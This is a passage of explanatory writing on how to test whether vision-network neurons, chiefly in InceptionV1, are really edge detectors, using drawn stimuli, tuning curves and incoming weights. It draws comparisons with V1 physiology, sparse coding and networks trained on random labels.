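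We can learn a lot about a filter from a few drawings, as three small examples show. The first two are the edge filter (−1, 0, +1) and the line filter (−1, 2, −1) from the opening section. The third, (1, −2, 2, −1), alternates in sign more often and suits fine stripes. Brightness in every pattern below ranges from 0 to 10, and the table gives each filter's peak activation after ReLU.

| Drawn pattern | Edge filter | Line filter | Stripe filter |
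|---|---|---|---|
| Step from dark to light | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Step from light to dark | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Line one pixel wide | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Inside a ramp, 0 2.5 5 7.5 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A researcher who drew only the first pattern would call all three filters edge detectors. The fine stripes distinguish the filters, because the edge filter does not respond to them and the stripe filter responds three times as strongly to them as to an edge. A researcher who used only the patterns in the first and last rows would still see no difference.

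### Tuning curves

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's activation as one property of the stimulus varies. Take a filter three pixels wide and three high, with the weights −1, 0, +1 in each row, and show it a patch whose brightness rises by 5 per pixel from left to right. Each row contributes 10, for a total of 30. If the researcher turns the patch by an angle θ, brightness rises by only 5 cos θ per pixel in the horizontal direction, so

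pre-activation = 30 cos θ + b

where b is the bias.

| Angle from the preferred orientation | No bias | Bias of −15 | Bias of −15, contrast doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 30° | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| 60° | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no bias, the activation falls to half its peak at 60 degrees. With a bias of −15, it does so at about 41 degrees, and doubling the contrast then widens this to about 51. How selective the neuron looks therefore depends on the contrast of the drawings, so a single tuning curve at full contrast is not enough to show how narrowly the neuron is tuned.

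Rotation also helps tell edges from lines. Turning an edge by 180 degrees swaps its dark and light sides, while turning a line by 180 degrees leaves it unchanged. A neuron for edges with the dark side on the left should therefore have one response peak over a full rotation, and a line neuron should have two equal peaks. Two equal peaks don't prove the line label, because a neuron that responds to vertical edges regardless of which side is dark will have them too. To separate these two cases, the researcher has to compare the neuron's responses to edges and lines directly.

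### Drawn curves in InceptionV1

Researchers studying InceptionV1's curve neurons in 2020 used drawings because ImageNet contains a wide variety of curves but doesn't label their radius or orientation. They wrote a program that draws a curve with any chosen orientation and curvature, ran a grid of these drawings through the network, and plotted the activation for each combination as a heatmap.

Simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The most effective drawings had roughly the orientation and curvature of the neuron's synthesized image. The size of the increase is less surprising given that these neurons do not activate on most photographs, and that a clean arc on a plain background is much clearer than most curves in photographs. The result still shows that the neurons can activate without clocks, plates or other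 objects that usually have curves.

The active region on the heatmap is a triangle because tightly curved drawings excite a neuron over a wide range of orientations, and nearly straight ones over a narrow range. The researchers explain that a tight curve contains many orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. Changing the colour, or filling in the shape instead of only outlining it, made little difference. The researchers consider these drawings their most compelling evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general and not to one kind of curve.

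At the narrow end of the triangle, where the drawings are almost straight, curve neurons still respond partially within a narrow band of orientations. Some response is expected because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, but the neurons might also have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers couldn't draw every shape, so they chose angles, in which two straight lines meet at a corner, as a hard test. The heatmap for angles had two thin bands of activity, one for each side of the angle, where that side lined up with the neuron's preferred curve. Activation was highest where the bands met, which is where the whole angle most resembled the curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in stages until it became an arc. The peak activation rose at every stage, and the space between the two bands filled in.

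This is the pattern to expect if the neuron gathers evidence for an arc from its parts. It is strong evidence against the idea that the neuron responds to anything with the right orientation, since rounding the corner should then have made little difference. Someone who tested a curve neuron only with straight edges would get a narrow tuning curve and could easily label the neuron an edge detector, so supposed edge neurons need testing with curves too.

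To test the whole family of curve neurons, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of them and recorded all the others. Each neuron's activation formed a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began. Drawn curves gave more detail, showing that the ten curve neurons in layer 3b leave two large gaps at the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom. The gaps exist partly because another type of neuron, the double curve detector, responds to curves in two different orientations and covers some of the missing ones. Whether curve neurons span every orientation therefore depends on which neurons are counted as curve neurons. The drawings also showed that curve neurons in the third convolutional layer and in 3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The researchers call these responses echoes, and they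 are gone by 3b.

The heatmaps also had thin streaks running through the triangles, where a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the neurons fragile, and they found the same problem in the second convolutional layer, among neurons for simple oriented stripes and edges. So a single drawing of an edge is a poor test even for the simplest neurons. Drawing each stimulus many times, with tiny shifts and rotations, and averaging the activations gives a more reliable curve. The spread around the average is also worth reporting, because a label can be right on average and still fail for an edge that a person couldn't tell apart from the others.

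### Bars or gratings

Physiologists had long disagreed about which stimuli to draw. During the 1960s, psychologists studying human vision came to accept that the visual system has parallel channels, each sensitive to a limited range of spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of stripes that fit into a given width, so fine stripes have a high frequency. Lennie and Movshon (2005), in *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway*, credit Russell De Valois, who had trained as a psychologist, and his colleagues with much of the work that applied this theory to single cells in the 1970s. Their main stimulus was the grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness usually rises and falls smoothly, leaving no sharp edges.

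The disagreement was about what cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) do. If they are edge and bar detectors, a response means that there is a border or line at a certain place. If they are filters for spatial frequency, a response measures how much of a certain stripe width and orientation the patch contains, and edges excite the cell only because an edge contains a little of every stripe width. The stripe filter in the first table is of the second kind, so "edge detector" is the wrong name for it even though it responds to every edge.

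In *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) first found each cell's best orientation and best drift speed for the stripes. They held both constant while they varied frequency and contrast, then held frequency and speed at their best values while they varied orientation. They measured spatial tuning in 358 cells but orientation tuning in only 222, partly because the full set of tests took several hours and they lost some cells before the end. At each frequency, they measured the contrast the cell needed to reach a fixed level of response, which avoids the problem with fixed contrasts in the second table. Many cells had quite narrow frequency tuning, and cells at the same distance from the centre of gaze preferred a wide range of frequencies. They concluded that V1 cells might best be considered two-dimensional spatial filters.

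Narrow tuning counts against the edge label because a filter with one dark side and one light side has broad tuning. The edge filter (−1, 0, +1) gives at least half its maximum response to smooth gratings with anything from 2.4 to 12 pixels per cycle, a fivefold range, or 2.3 octaves (an octave is a doubling). Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, put the typical bandwidth of these cells at about 1.4 octaves in spatial frequency, a 2.6-fold range, and about 45 degrees in orientation. A linear filter generally needs several alternating stripes to get a frequency band that narrow.

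For simple cells, the two descriptions are closer than the dispute suggests. A linear filter's response to a pattern is the sum of its responses to the parts. For example, the step 0 0 0 10 10 is the sum of two lines, 0 0 0 10 0 and 0 0 0 0 10. Centred on the third value, the edge filter gives 10 for the first line, 0 for the second and 10 for the step. Edges and bars are also sums of gratings, so anyone who knows a linear filter's response to every grating can calculate its response to any edge or bar. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978) tested this on real cells in *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells in the Cat's Striate Cortex* and found that receptive fields mapped with thin lines agreed with those predicted from gratings. Where that holds, bars and gratings are two ways of measuring the same weights. The remaining dispute is over the name, which should depend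 on which patterns excite the cell most and how sharply it distinguishes them.

Complex cells are harder to test because their responses don't add up in this way. De Valois and his co-authors distinguished the two types with a stationary grating whose light and dark stripes kept swapping places, shown at eight positions. A simple cell gave almost no response at some positions, because the light gained in one half of its central region cancelled the light lost in the other. A complex cell responded at every position, twice per cycle. With a drifting grating, a simple cell fires in time with the passing stripes, while a complex cell mostly fires more overall. The size of the modulation in firing divided by the rise in average firing measures this difference. A linear filter followed by ReLU, with no bias, should give a ratio of π/2 (about 1.57), and De Valois and colleagues counted cells above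 1 as linear. Researchers can compute this ratio for a network's neurons by sliding a grating across the image.

They wanted a number for each cell because they distrusted classification by example, including their own. Examples from opposite ends of a continuum look like two distinct types even if the cells in between form an unbroken series. The same objection applies to showing three clear edge neurons beside three clear line neurons.

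*Qualitative shape from shading* (2025) observes that these cells can also serve as detectors of luminance curvature, meaning places where brightness bulges or dips, which adds a third candidate name. For example, the line filter (−1, 2, −1) gives 4 at each of its three positions on the smooth bulge 0 6 8 6 0, which resembles the highlight on a round pillar and contains neither an edge nor a line. In a theory of how people see shape from shading, that response is useful information rather than an edge detector's error.

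### Patterns that nobody thought to draw

A test with drawn stimuli can only decide between the patterns that somebody drew. Olshausen made this a general complaint about V1 research in a 2004 talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, and published the argument with David Field the following year. The talk listed five problems: biased sampling of cells, biased stimuli (bars, spots and gratings), biased theories, the dependence of cells on each other and on context, and the difference between laboratory conditions and natural vision. The 85 percent is an estimate of how much was still unexplained. Physiologists had studied perhaps 40 percent of the cells, and their models explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16 percent explained, which leaves about 85 percent.

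That calculation is rough, and it counts every unrecorded cell as one that nobody could explain. But later surveys suggest a similar conclusion. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* reports that fewer than 10 percent of 60,000 mouse visual neurons in the Allen Brain Observatory recordings behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably to some stimulus, but more selectively than the model allows. The others did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment.

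Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used an optimization procedure to choose the pictures. They showed 5,000 photographs to awake mice, recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five animals, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. The network reached about 78 percent of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. For 150 reliable neurons per mouse, they then synthesized the image that most excited the neuron's counterpart in the network, much as researchers do for InceptionV1. Over the following days, they showed these images to the mice and recorded the same neurons' responses.

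Many of the synthesized images had corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular dots, rather than resembling the Gabor patterns expected from the usual account of V1. Gabor patterns are small patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edge. To make the comparison fair, the researchers searched a fine grid of Gabor patterns for the one that activated each model neuron most strongly, and tested it against the synthesized image in one mouse. They made similar comparisons with photographs.

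| Rival to the synthesized image | Neurons that preferred the synthesized image | Significantly so | Neurons that significantly preferred the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gabor pattern | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The result is strong evidence that Gabor patterns are not the best stimuli for these neurons, but weaker evidence against orientation tuning. A cell can respond more to a checkerboard than to any edge and still respond more to vertical edges than to horizontal ones. On average, only 1.6 percent of 5,000 photographs drove a model neuron to more than half of its response to the synthesized image, so the optimal stimulus is far from what the neuron normally responds to. Walker and colleagues also used the synthesized images as linear filters. These filters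 predicted responses less well than ordinary linear receptive fields did, so the image that activates a neuron most is not necessarily the best simple description of its behaviour.

Related findings come from monkeys, which matters because mice have poor eyesight and their V1 might be unusual. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization of Macaque V1 Neurons* reports that models built on complex shapes predict macaque V1 responses much better than models built on Gabor patterns, especially for neurons already known to prefer complex patterns. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, sort the receptive fields of macaque simple cells into small spots with no orientation, Gabor-like patches with several stripes, and long edge detectors. Kindel and colleagues (2017), in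 *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, trained networks to predict V1 firing and came within 10 percent of the best possible accuracy for 15 percent of the neurons. Some of these well-predicted neurons responded to textures anywhere in the image.

Texture matters most for the edge label in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers synthesized 20 images for each neuron instead of one. They made the images as different from each other as possible while keeping each one's predicted response to at least 85 percent of the maximum. They first tested the method on simulated cells whose behaviour they knew. As expected, the 20 images were almost identical for a simple cell, and for a complex cell the stripes shifted but kept their width and orientation.

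In many real neurons, however, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed, coarse pattern, while the other accepted different crops of the same fine texture. When Ding and colleagues showed the images to the mice, the neurons responded about 75 percent as strongly as they did to the single best image, not far below the predicted 85 percent. The researchers suggest that such cells help to find object boundaries where fine detail meets a smoother surface, which is also the proposed role of the high-low frequency neurons in InceptionV1. A physiologist who tested one of these cells with bars and gratings might have found a preferred orientation but missed that half the receptive field responded to texture.

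### A test for a supposed vertical-edge group

Suppose a researcher has labelled twelve early neurons "vertical edge detectors" based on their top photographs. To test them, the researcher first finds the position, darker side and colours of the step edge that activates each neuron most, and then keeps these fixed, following the order that De Valois and his co-authors used. The activation for this edge counts as 100 percent, and every other drawing ranges between the same two brightness values. The researcher also shows plain dark, grey and light patches as a control, because neurons P and Q from the section on synthesized images would fail it.

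| Drawing | What to vary | Expected of a vertical-edge neuron | Result that refutes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step edge | Contrast and position | Activation grows with contrast and depends on where the edge falls | A plain patch does as well as the step |
| Thin line | Width, from one pixel to wider than the receptive field | Activation levels off as the line widens | A narrow line gives twice the response to the step |
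| Smooth ramp | The distance over which brightness changes | Activation falls as the ramp gets longer | A ramp across the whole receptive field gives more than half |
| Grating | Stripe width and position | No stripe width does much better than a single step | One narrow range of widths gives twice the response to the step |
| Texture beside plain grey, equal average brightness | Type of texture, and its side | A small fraction of the response to the step | More than half |
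| Rotated copies of the step | Angle, every 10 degrees through the full circle | One peak close to vertical | A flat curve, or a peak elsewhere |

The cut-offs of half and double are choices, and the researcher should fix them before looking at any activations. An edge detector may also respond to lines or gratings, since both contain borders. The label is wrong if a pattern other than an edge activates the neuron much more strongly than the best edge does at the same contrast. The stripe filter in the first table fails this test because its response is 30 for fine stripes and 10 for a step. The line filter also fails, with a response of 20 for the thin line and 10 for a step.

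The ramp is the hardest of the six tests for a true edge neuron to pass. Whether a filter seven pixels wide, like those in InceptionV1's first layer, passes depends on its weights. With the weights (−1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1), a central step gives 30 and a ramp from 0 to 10 across all seven pixels gives 20, or 67 percent, so the filter fails. It is better described as comparing the left half of the patch with the right half. A filter with the weights (0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0) passes, because the step gives 10 and the ramp about 3.3, or 33 percent. The three-pixel filter (−1, 0, +1) fails because a ramp of 0, 5, 10 excites it as much as a step, as in the opening section.

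Texture stimuli need careful drawing because matching the average brightness on both sides of a border doesn't remove local differences. Where a checkerboard of 0s and 10s meets plain grey at 5, each square at the border still differs from the grey beside it. The three-by-three filter described earlier gives 5 at such a border and 30 for a full step, so a weak response to the texture border is no reason to reject the edge label. A response as strong as the response to the step is reason to doubt the label. If the neuron also responds more strongly when the texture is on a particular side, it probably belongs with the high-low frequency neurons.

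Rotated copies of the edge test both the individual neurons and the group. Each of the twelve neurons should respond most strongly within perhaps 15 degrees of vertical. A group called "vertical edge detectors", without further qualification, should also contain neurons for both directions, dark on the left and dark on the right, or neurons that accept either. If all twelve respond only to edges that are dark on the left, the group detects only half of the edges its name covers. The test should also include curved edges. If activation rises as the researcher bends the step into an arc, the neuron is an early curve detector that also tolerates straight edges.

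The researcher has to test the rest of the layer to find out whether there is a distinct group. For every neuron, the researcher can divide its strongest response to a thin line by its strongest response to a step. If the ratios cluster around 1 and around 2, edge neurons and line neurons are separate types. If the ratios spread evenly from 1 to 2, each of the twelve neurons may have passed fairly, but the group's membership depends on where the researcher put the cut-off.

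All of these drawings have plain backgrounds, unlike the photographs the network was trained on. The last test is therefore to add the same faint vertical step to crops of sky, gravel, fur and brick, and to compare the neuron's activation with and without it. If the step added 50 to the activation on sky and nothing on gravel, that would mean that other parts of the pattern suppress the neuron's response, and that its coverage in real photographs is lower than the clean drawings suggest.

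## Reading the detector from its incoming weights

All the tests so far involve showing a neuron pictures and recording its activation. Because the activation comes from a weighted sum, a researcher can also read the weights and work out which inputs must raise it. Tests with pictures can't rule out a response to a pattern nobody thought to show. But any pattern can affect the neuron only through the weights, so a full account of the weights would cover all possible pictures.

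Neurons P and Q from the section on synthesized images respond most to the same edge, but their incoming weights make them easy to tell apart. P computes 5 − 5 × left + right, so it mostly responds to darkness on the left. Q computes 1 − left + 5 × right, so it mostly responds to light on the right. The positive and negative weights in each neuron don't cancel on a plain patch, unlike those in an edge filter such as (−1, 0, +1).

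### First-layer filters as pictures

The 147 weights of a first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 apply directly to red, green and blue pixel values, so a researcher can display them as a small colour picture, with grey for zero. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues note in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) that such pictures are common in research papers, but that hardly anyone looks at the weights of later layers.

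Researchers who sorted InceptionV1's early neurons into groups found mostly two kinds of filter in the first layer of every vision network they examined. One kind is the Gabor filter. For vertical stripes, its weight at position (x, y), measured from the centre, is

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

The first factor makes the pattern fade towards the rim, at a rate set by s. The second produces stripes, where λ is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. At φ = 0, a positive stripe runs down the middle with a negative one on each side, which makes a line filter. At φ = −90°, the left side is negative and the right side positive, which makes an edge filter. With λ = 4, this filter's weights at x = −1, 0 and 1 are proportional to −1, 0 and +1, which matches the filter from the opening section. Phases in between give a mixture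 of the two, so the boundary between edge filters and line filters is a matter of choice.

The other kind is the colour-contrast filter, which responds where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. Suppose a filter's weights for red, green and blue are (−1, −1, +2) on the left and (+1, +1, −2) on the right. Blue (0, 0, 10) beside yellow (10, 10, 0) gives 20 + 20 = 40. Black beside white gives 0, because the three weights on each side sum to zero. Researchers put this neuron in a different group from the Gabor filters, but it is an edge detector if an edge is any sharp change in brightness or colour, and not if only brightness counts.

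InceptionV1's first-layer filters are untidy versions of both kinds. The researchers suspect that the training signal was too weak when it reached this layer, since the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but they can't confirm this. A picture of the weights also leaves out the bias. With a bias of −15, the filter (−1, 0, +1) looks the same but doesn't fire at steps smaller than 15.

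### Adding up filters in the second layer

The second convolutional layer has filters one position wide, so a single weight connects each of its neurons to each first-layer neuron. Some second-layer neurons have positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs in which one filter is the negative of the other. Researchers call these second-layer neurons complex Gabor neurons, after the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described. They respond to an edge of the right orientation almost regardless of its exact position or which side is dark.

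Suppose a second-layer neuron adds up the activations of four of the small filters used earlier, with a weight of 1 each and no bias.

| Patch | (−1, 0, +1) | (+1, 0, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to light, 0 0 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| The same edge one pixel to the left, 0 10 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Light to dark, 10 0 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
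| The same edge one pixel to the right, 10 10 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Thin light line, 0 10 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ramp, 0 5 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain, 10 10 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 20 for all four edges, though no single filter responds to all of them. If d is the difference between the right and left pixels, the first two filters compute d and −d, which would cancel without ReLU. With ReLU, their sum is max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|, the size of the difference. In InceptionV1, the pooling step between the two layers makes the detector somewhat less sensitive to position, because an edge can move slightly within a pooling window without changing the largest value there.

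This neuron is a better edge detector than (−1, 0, +1) in that the ramp now produces only half the response that a step does. A bias of −10 would remove the response to the ramp, but also the response to any step of height 5 or less. However, the neuron responds to a thin line exactly as it does to an edge, and its output no longer shows which side was dark. "Oriented contrast" would describe it more accurately than "edge".

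Other neurons in the layer combine Gabor filters of more varied orientations or respond to coarser patterns. To decide which of them belong in the group, a researcher can list the orientations of the filters that feed each one. A vertical-edge neuron should get most of its positive weight from near-vertical filters.

### From lines to curves

The third convolutional layer has filters three positions wide and three high, so a neuron can combine edges at different places. Suppose two neurons have positive weights from the same vertical complex Gabor neuron and differ only in where those weights sit in the grid. The neuron with weights down the middle column responds to one long vertical contour, while the neuron with weights across the middle row responds to several vertical edges side by side, or stripes. About a quarter of the neurons in this layer respond more to a single longer line than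 to a Gabor pattern. Others respond to corners or very small curves. All of these still fire moderately at incomplete versions of their pattern.

The ten curve neurons in layer 3b get their input mainly from line neurons and simpler curve neurons in 3a. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 by 5 grid of weights between an early curve neuron and a 3b curve neuron of the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. At each point of the arc, the early neuron detects a short piece of curve running in the right direction. Early neurons that detect curves of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. If the orientations of the early neuron and the 3b neuron differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two match better.

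Suppose there are five such points. At each one, the detector has a weight of 2 from the matching early neuron and a weight of −1 from the opposite one. The detector's bias is −50, and each early neuron outputs 10 where it detects its piece of curve.

| Pattern | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full arc, five matching points | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Broken arc, three matching points | 60 | 10 | 10 |
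| Straight line, one matching point | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Opposite arc, five opposing points | −50 | −100 | 0 |

Photographs ranked by the pre-activation of 3b:379 came in the same order. The weights explain why, which the photographs could not.

The grid of weights also rotates with the curve neuron's preferred orientation. Since the line and early curve neurons come in rotated families too, this symmetry cuts the amount researchers have to understand by a factor of about 50.

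The incoming weights also help explain why synthesized images of curve neurons show small lines sticking out of the curve at right angles. *Curve Detectors* (2020), the study that examined 3b:379, attributes these lines partly to "combed edge" neurons in the third convolutional layer, which respond to several short lines protruding from a longer one and feed the later curve neurons. Another group of neurons in that layer responds to nested curves of increasing radius, which may be why the 3b neurons tolerate both tight and wide curves.

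Incoming weights can also show that an edge label is wrong, as when high-low frequency neurons are mistaken for edge detectors. Voss and her co-authors analysed the weights from the layer below to six of these neurons using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns. Two patterns explained much of the table, one combining neurons for fine texture and the other combining neurons for smooth areas. The high-low frequency neurons differ mainly in where they place these two patterns. A neuron for ordinary edges should have its largest weights from line or edge neurons along the border.

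### Setting the weights by hand

One way to test whether a plausible explanation of a circuit leaves out something essential is to build the circuit from the explanation alone. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) does this for the curve neurons. Chris Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers of an artificial network, without copying the learned weights. The network follows the same plan as InceptionV1. Gabor filters feed simple line neurons, these feed better line neurons and early curves, and those feed the final curve neurons. At each stage the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape.

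The circuit has about 50,000 weights, less than 1 percent of InceptionV1's total. The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks and compared the activations. The hand-built neurons' activations approximated those of the learned neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

This is much harder than giving a plausible explanation of a few large weights. If the researchers had misunderstood how lines combine into curves, the error would probably have shown up in the hand-built neurons' tuning. The result is strong evidence that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the learned neurons do nothing else, because the comparison used the stimuli that the circuit was meant to handle. The hand-built neurons also tolerate less variation in colour and texture than the learned ones, so some of the learned weights must serve a purpose that the explanation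 leaves out.

A stricter test is to put the hand-built neurons into InceptionV1 and see whether it still classifies photographs correctly. *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of open research problems, reports that the researchers did this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. The agreement on drawn curves is the firmer result, because Nanda gives no figure, warns that image models are outside his expertise, and lists as an open problem how much performance a hand-built version can recover.

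### What the weights leave unexplained

The account of the curve circuit rests on the largest weights. A 3b curve neuron receives input from 256 neurons in 3a at 25 positions each, which makes 6,400 weights. Suppose 100 of them are 0.5, the other 6,300 have a size of 0.01, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 50. If the small ones have random signs, they typically add or subtract about 0.8. If they are all positive, they contribute 63, more than the large ones. So the small weights matter if many of them act together on some pattern, and a researcher who looks only at the large ones would miss that effect. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the curve neurons, but they acknowledge that many smaller weights remain unexplained. Voss and colleagues write "We don't know" when they ask how much these weights matter.

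Another problem is that the 6,400 weights don't exist in the network as such. To save computation, InceptionV1 first compresses the 256 channels into 32, applies ReLU, and then applies the 5 by 5 filters. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights together to get a direct connection:

W_i = Σ v_j u_ji, summed over the 32 compressed channels j

Here u_ji is the weight from neuron i in 3a to channel j, and v_j is the weight from that channel to the curve neuron at a given position. The calculation omits the ReLU in between, so it is exact only for channels that the ReLU leaves unchanged.

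Multiplying out the weights fails badly in the complex Gabor example because it adds the neuron's four filters, which cancel: (−1, 0, +1) + (+1, 0, −1) + (−1, 2, −1) + (1, −2, 1) = (0, 0, 0). This result implies that no pixel affects the neuron, yet the neuron gives 20 for every edge in the table. Voss and colleagues describe the same cancellation in real boundary neurons, which respond to a change of texture in either direction, and suggest two ways to avoid it: computing the gradient for a particular image, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce.

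Weights also become harder to read with depth. As Olah explains in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on this work, first-layer weights can be read directly because they apply to pixels, but interpreting a later weight requires understanding both neurons it connects. A weight of 2 from neuron 57 can't be interpreted until neuron 57 has a label, and that label may be based on just a few of the images that activate it most. If the label is wrong, the account of the next layer will inherit the error. Polysemantic neurons make this worse. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

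Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, the group understood about 24 percent of the rest. Edge neurons are the easiest case because they are in the lowest layers, where a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels.

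### Edge filters without a task

Even a complete reading of the weights shows only how a neuron computes its activation, not why the network learned to compute it that way. Networks trained to recognise objects have edge filters, but similar filters appear in systems that don't recognise objects, so we can't conclude from the weights that a network learned them because edges outline objects.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe patches of natural photographs, with no labels of any kind. Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds each patch by adding up a set of learned patterns, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ. Training adjusts the patterns to make this cost small:

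cost = Σ (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt patch, and the second penalizes total activity, so training favours patterns that can describe a patch with little activity. For example, if each pattern is a single bright pixel, rebuilding the patch 0 0 10 10 takes two activities of 10, a total of 20. With a step-shaped pattern of the same overall strength, it takes one activity of about 14. Photographs contain many borders, so edge-shaped patterns lower the total penalty. The patterns that Olshausen and Field obtained resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, though not perfectly.

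Zylberberg and colleagues got a closer match with 1,536 model neurons trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Their network learned all three kinds of receptive field that they describe in macaque simple cells, including the long edge detectors. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, studied the next stage of processing by applying a related statistical method to the outputs of modelled complex cells. The learned features combine coarse and fine stripes at the same place and orientation, as a sharp edge does. The input doesn't have to be photographs. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* obtained Gabor-like filters from computer-generated waves of activity, a model of how an animal's visual system might develop before it sees anything.

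The reason these shapes emerge is less settled than the fact that they do. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compared oriented, edge-like filters with two alternatives, one of which had no regular structure. The oriented filters had no clear advantage in removing redundancy or coding images efficiently. So a filter's shape is poor evidence of its purpose, even when that purpose is only to describe the image.

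Networks trained on random labels are a more direct comparison with InceptionV1, because they are classifiers too. Shuffling the labels removes their connection to the pictures, so the network can succeed only by memorising. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. They showed its first-layer filters beside those of a network trained on the real labels, and argued that the comparison supports the idea that networks learn patterns shared between pictures even when the labels are random. They compared the filters by eye and did not measure how edge-like they were.

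Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that, for inputs with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, training on random labels gives first-layer weights the same principal components as the data. The principal components of image patches are the independent directions in which the patches vary, ordered by the amount of variation. Neither the starting weights nor the random labels have a preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights has to come from the inputs. In experiments with CIFAR-10, the weights' components aligned closely with the data's, whether the labels were random or real. The researchers explain the result for real labels by arguing that a patch as small as 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about what the whole picture shows.

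This does not prove that random labels produce clean edge filters. The alignment is a property of many filters taken together. Maennel and colleagues estimated it from 70 networks with 64 filters each, and they note that it isn't obvious in individual filters. Also, principal components of photographs tend to be waves that cover the whole patch, whereas a Gabor filter has localized stripes.

The result shows that much of the structure in a first layer can come from the pictures alone, whatever their labels. A filter with a dark half and a light half might help InceptionV1 find the outline of a dog, but in a network trained on random labels, the same weights can only help tell memorised photographs apart.

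## What later layers do with an edge-like neuron

Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network on pictures of smooth surfaces that had no sharp edges. Its neurons still developed receptive fields like those of the cells in visual cortex that people usually call edge or bar detectors. The network used these neurons to work out from the shading how each surface curved. In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that it is hard to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field alone, without also considering its connections to later stages, which they called its projective field.

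### Curvature from shading

*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), a set of notes for a neuroscience course, describes the network in detail. Sejnowski and Lehky generated 2,000 pictures of matte surfaces shaped like domes and bowls, varying the direction of the light, the position of the surface and its two principal curvatures. These are the greatest and least curvatures at a point, which always run at right angles to each other. An egg lying on its side, for example, curves gently along its length and more tightly across it. The network had to output both curvatures and their orientation, whatever the direction of the light. Sejnowski and Lehky left sharp boundaries out of the pictures so that shading would be the only clue.

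The network had three layers. The first had 122 input neurons, two for each of 61 points in the picture. One responded to a spot brighter than its surroundings and the other to a spot darker than its surroundings, as cells in the retina do. The second layer had 27 hidden neurons, whose weights started at small random values. The 24 output neurons formed a grid of four rows and six columns, and each column stood for a different orientation. Two rows stood for the smaller curvature, one for convex surfaces and one for concave, and the other two did the same for the larger curvature. After about 40,000 training steps, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also worked well on new pictures.

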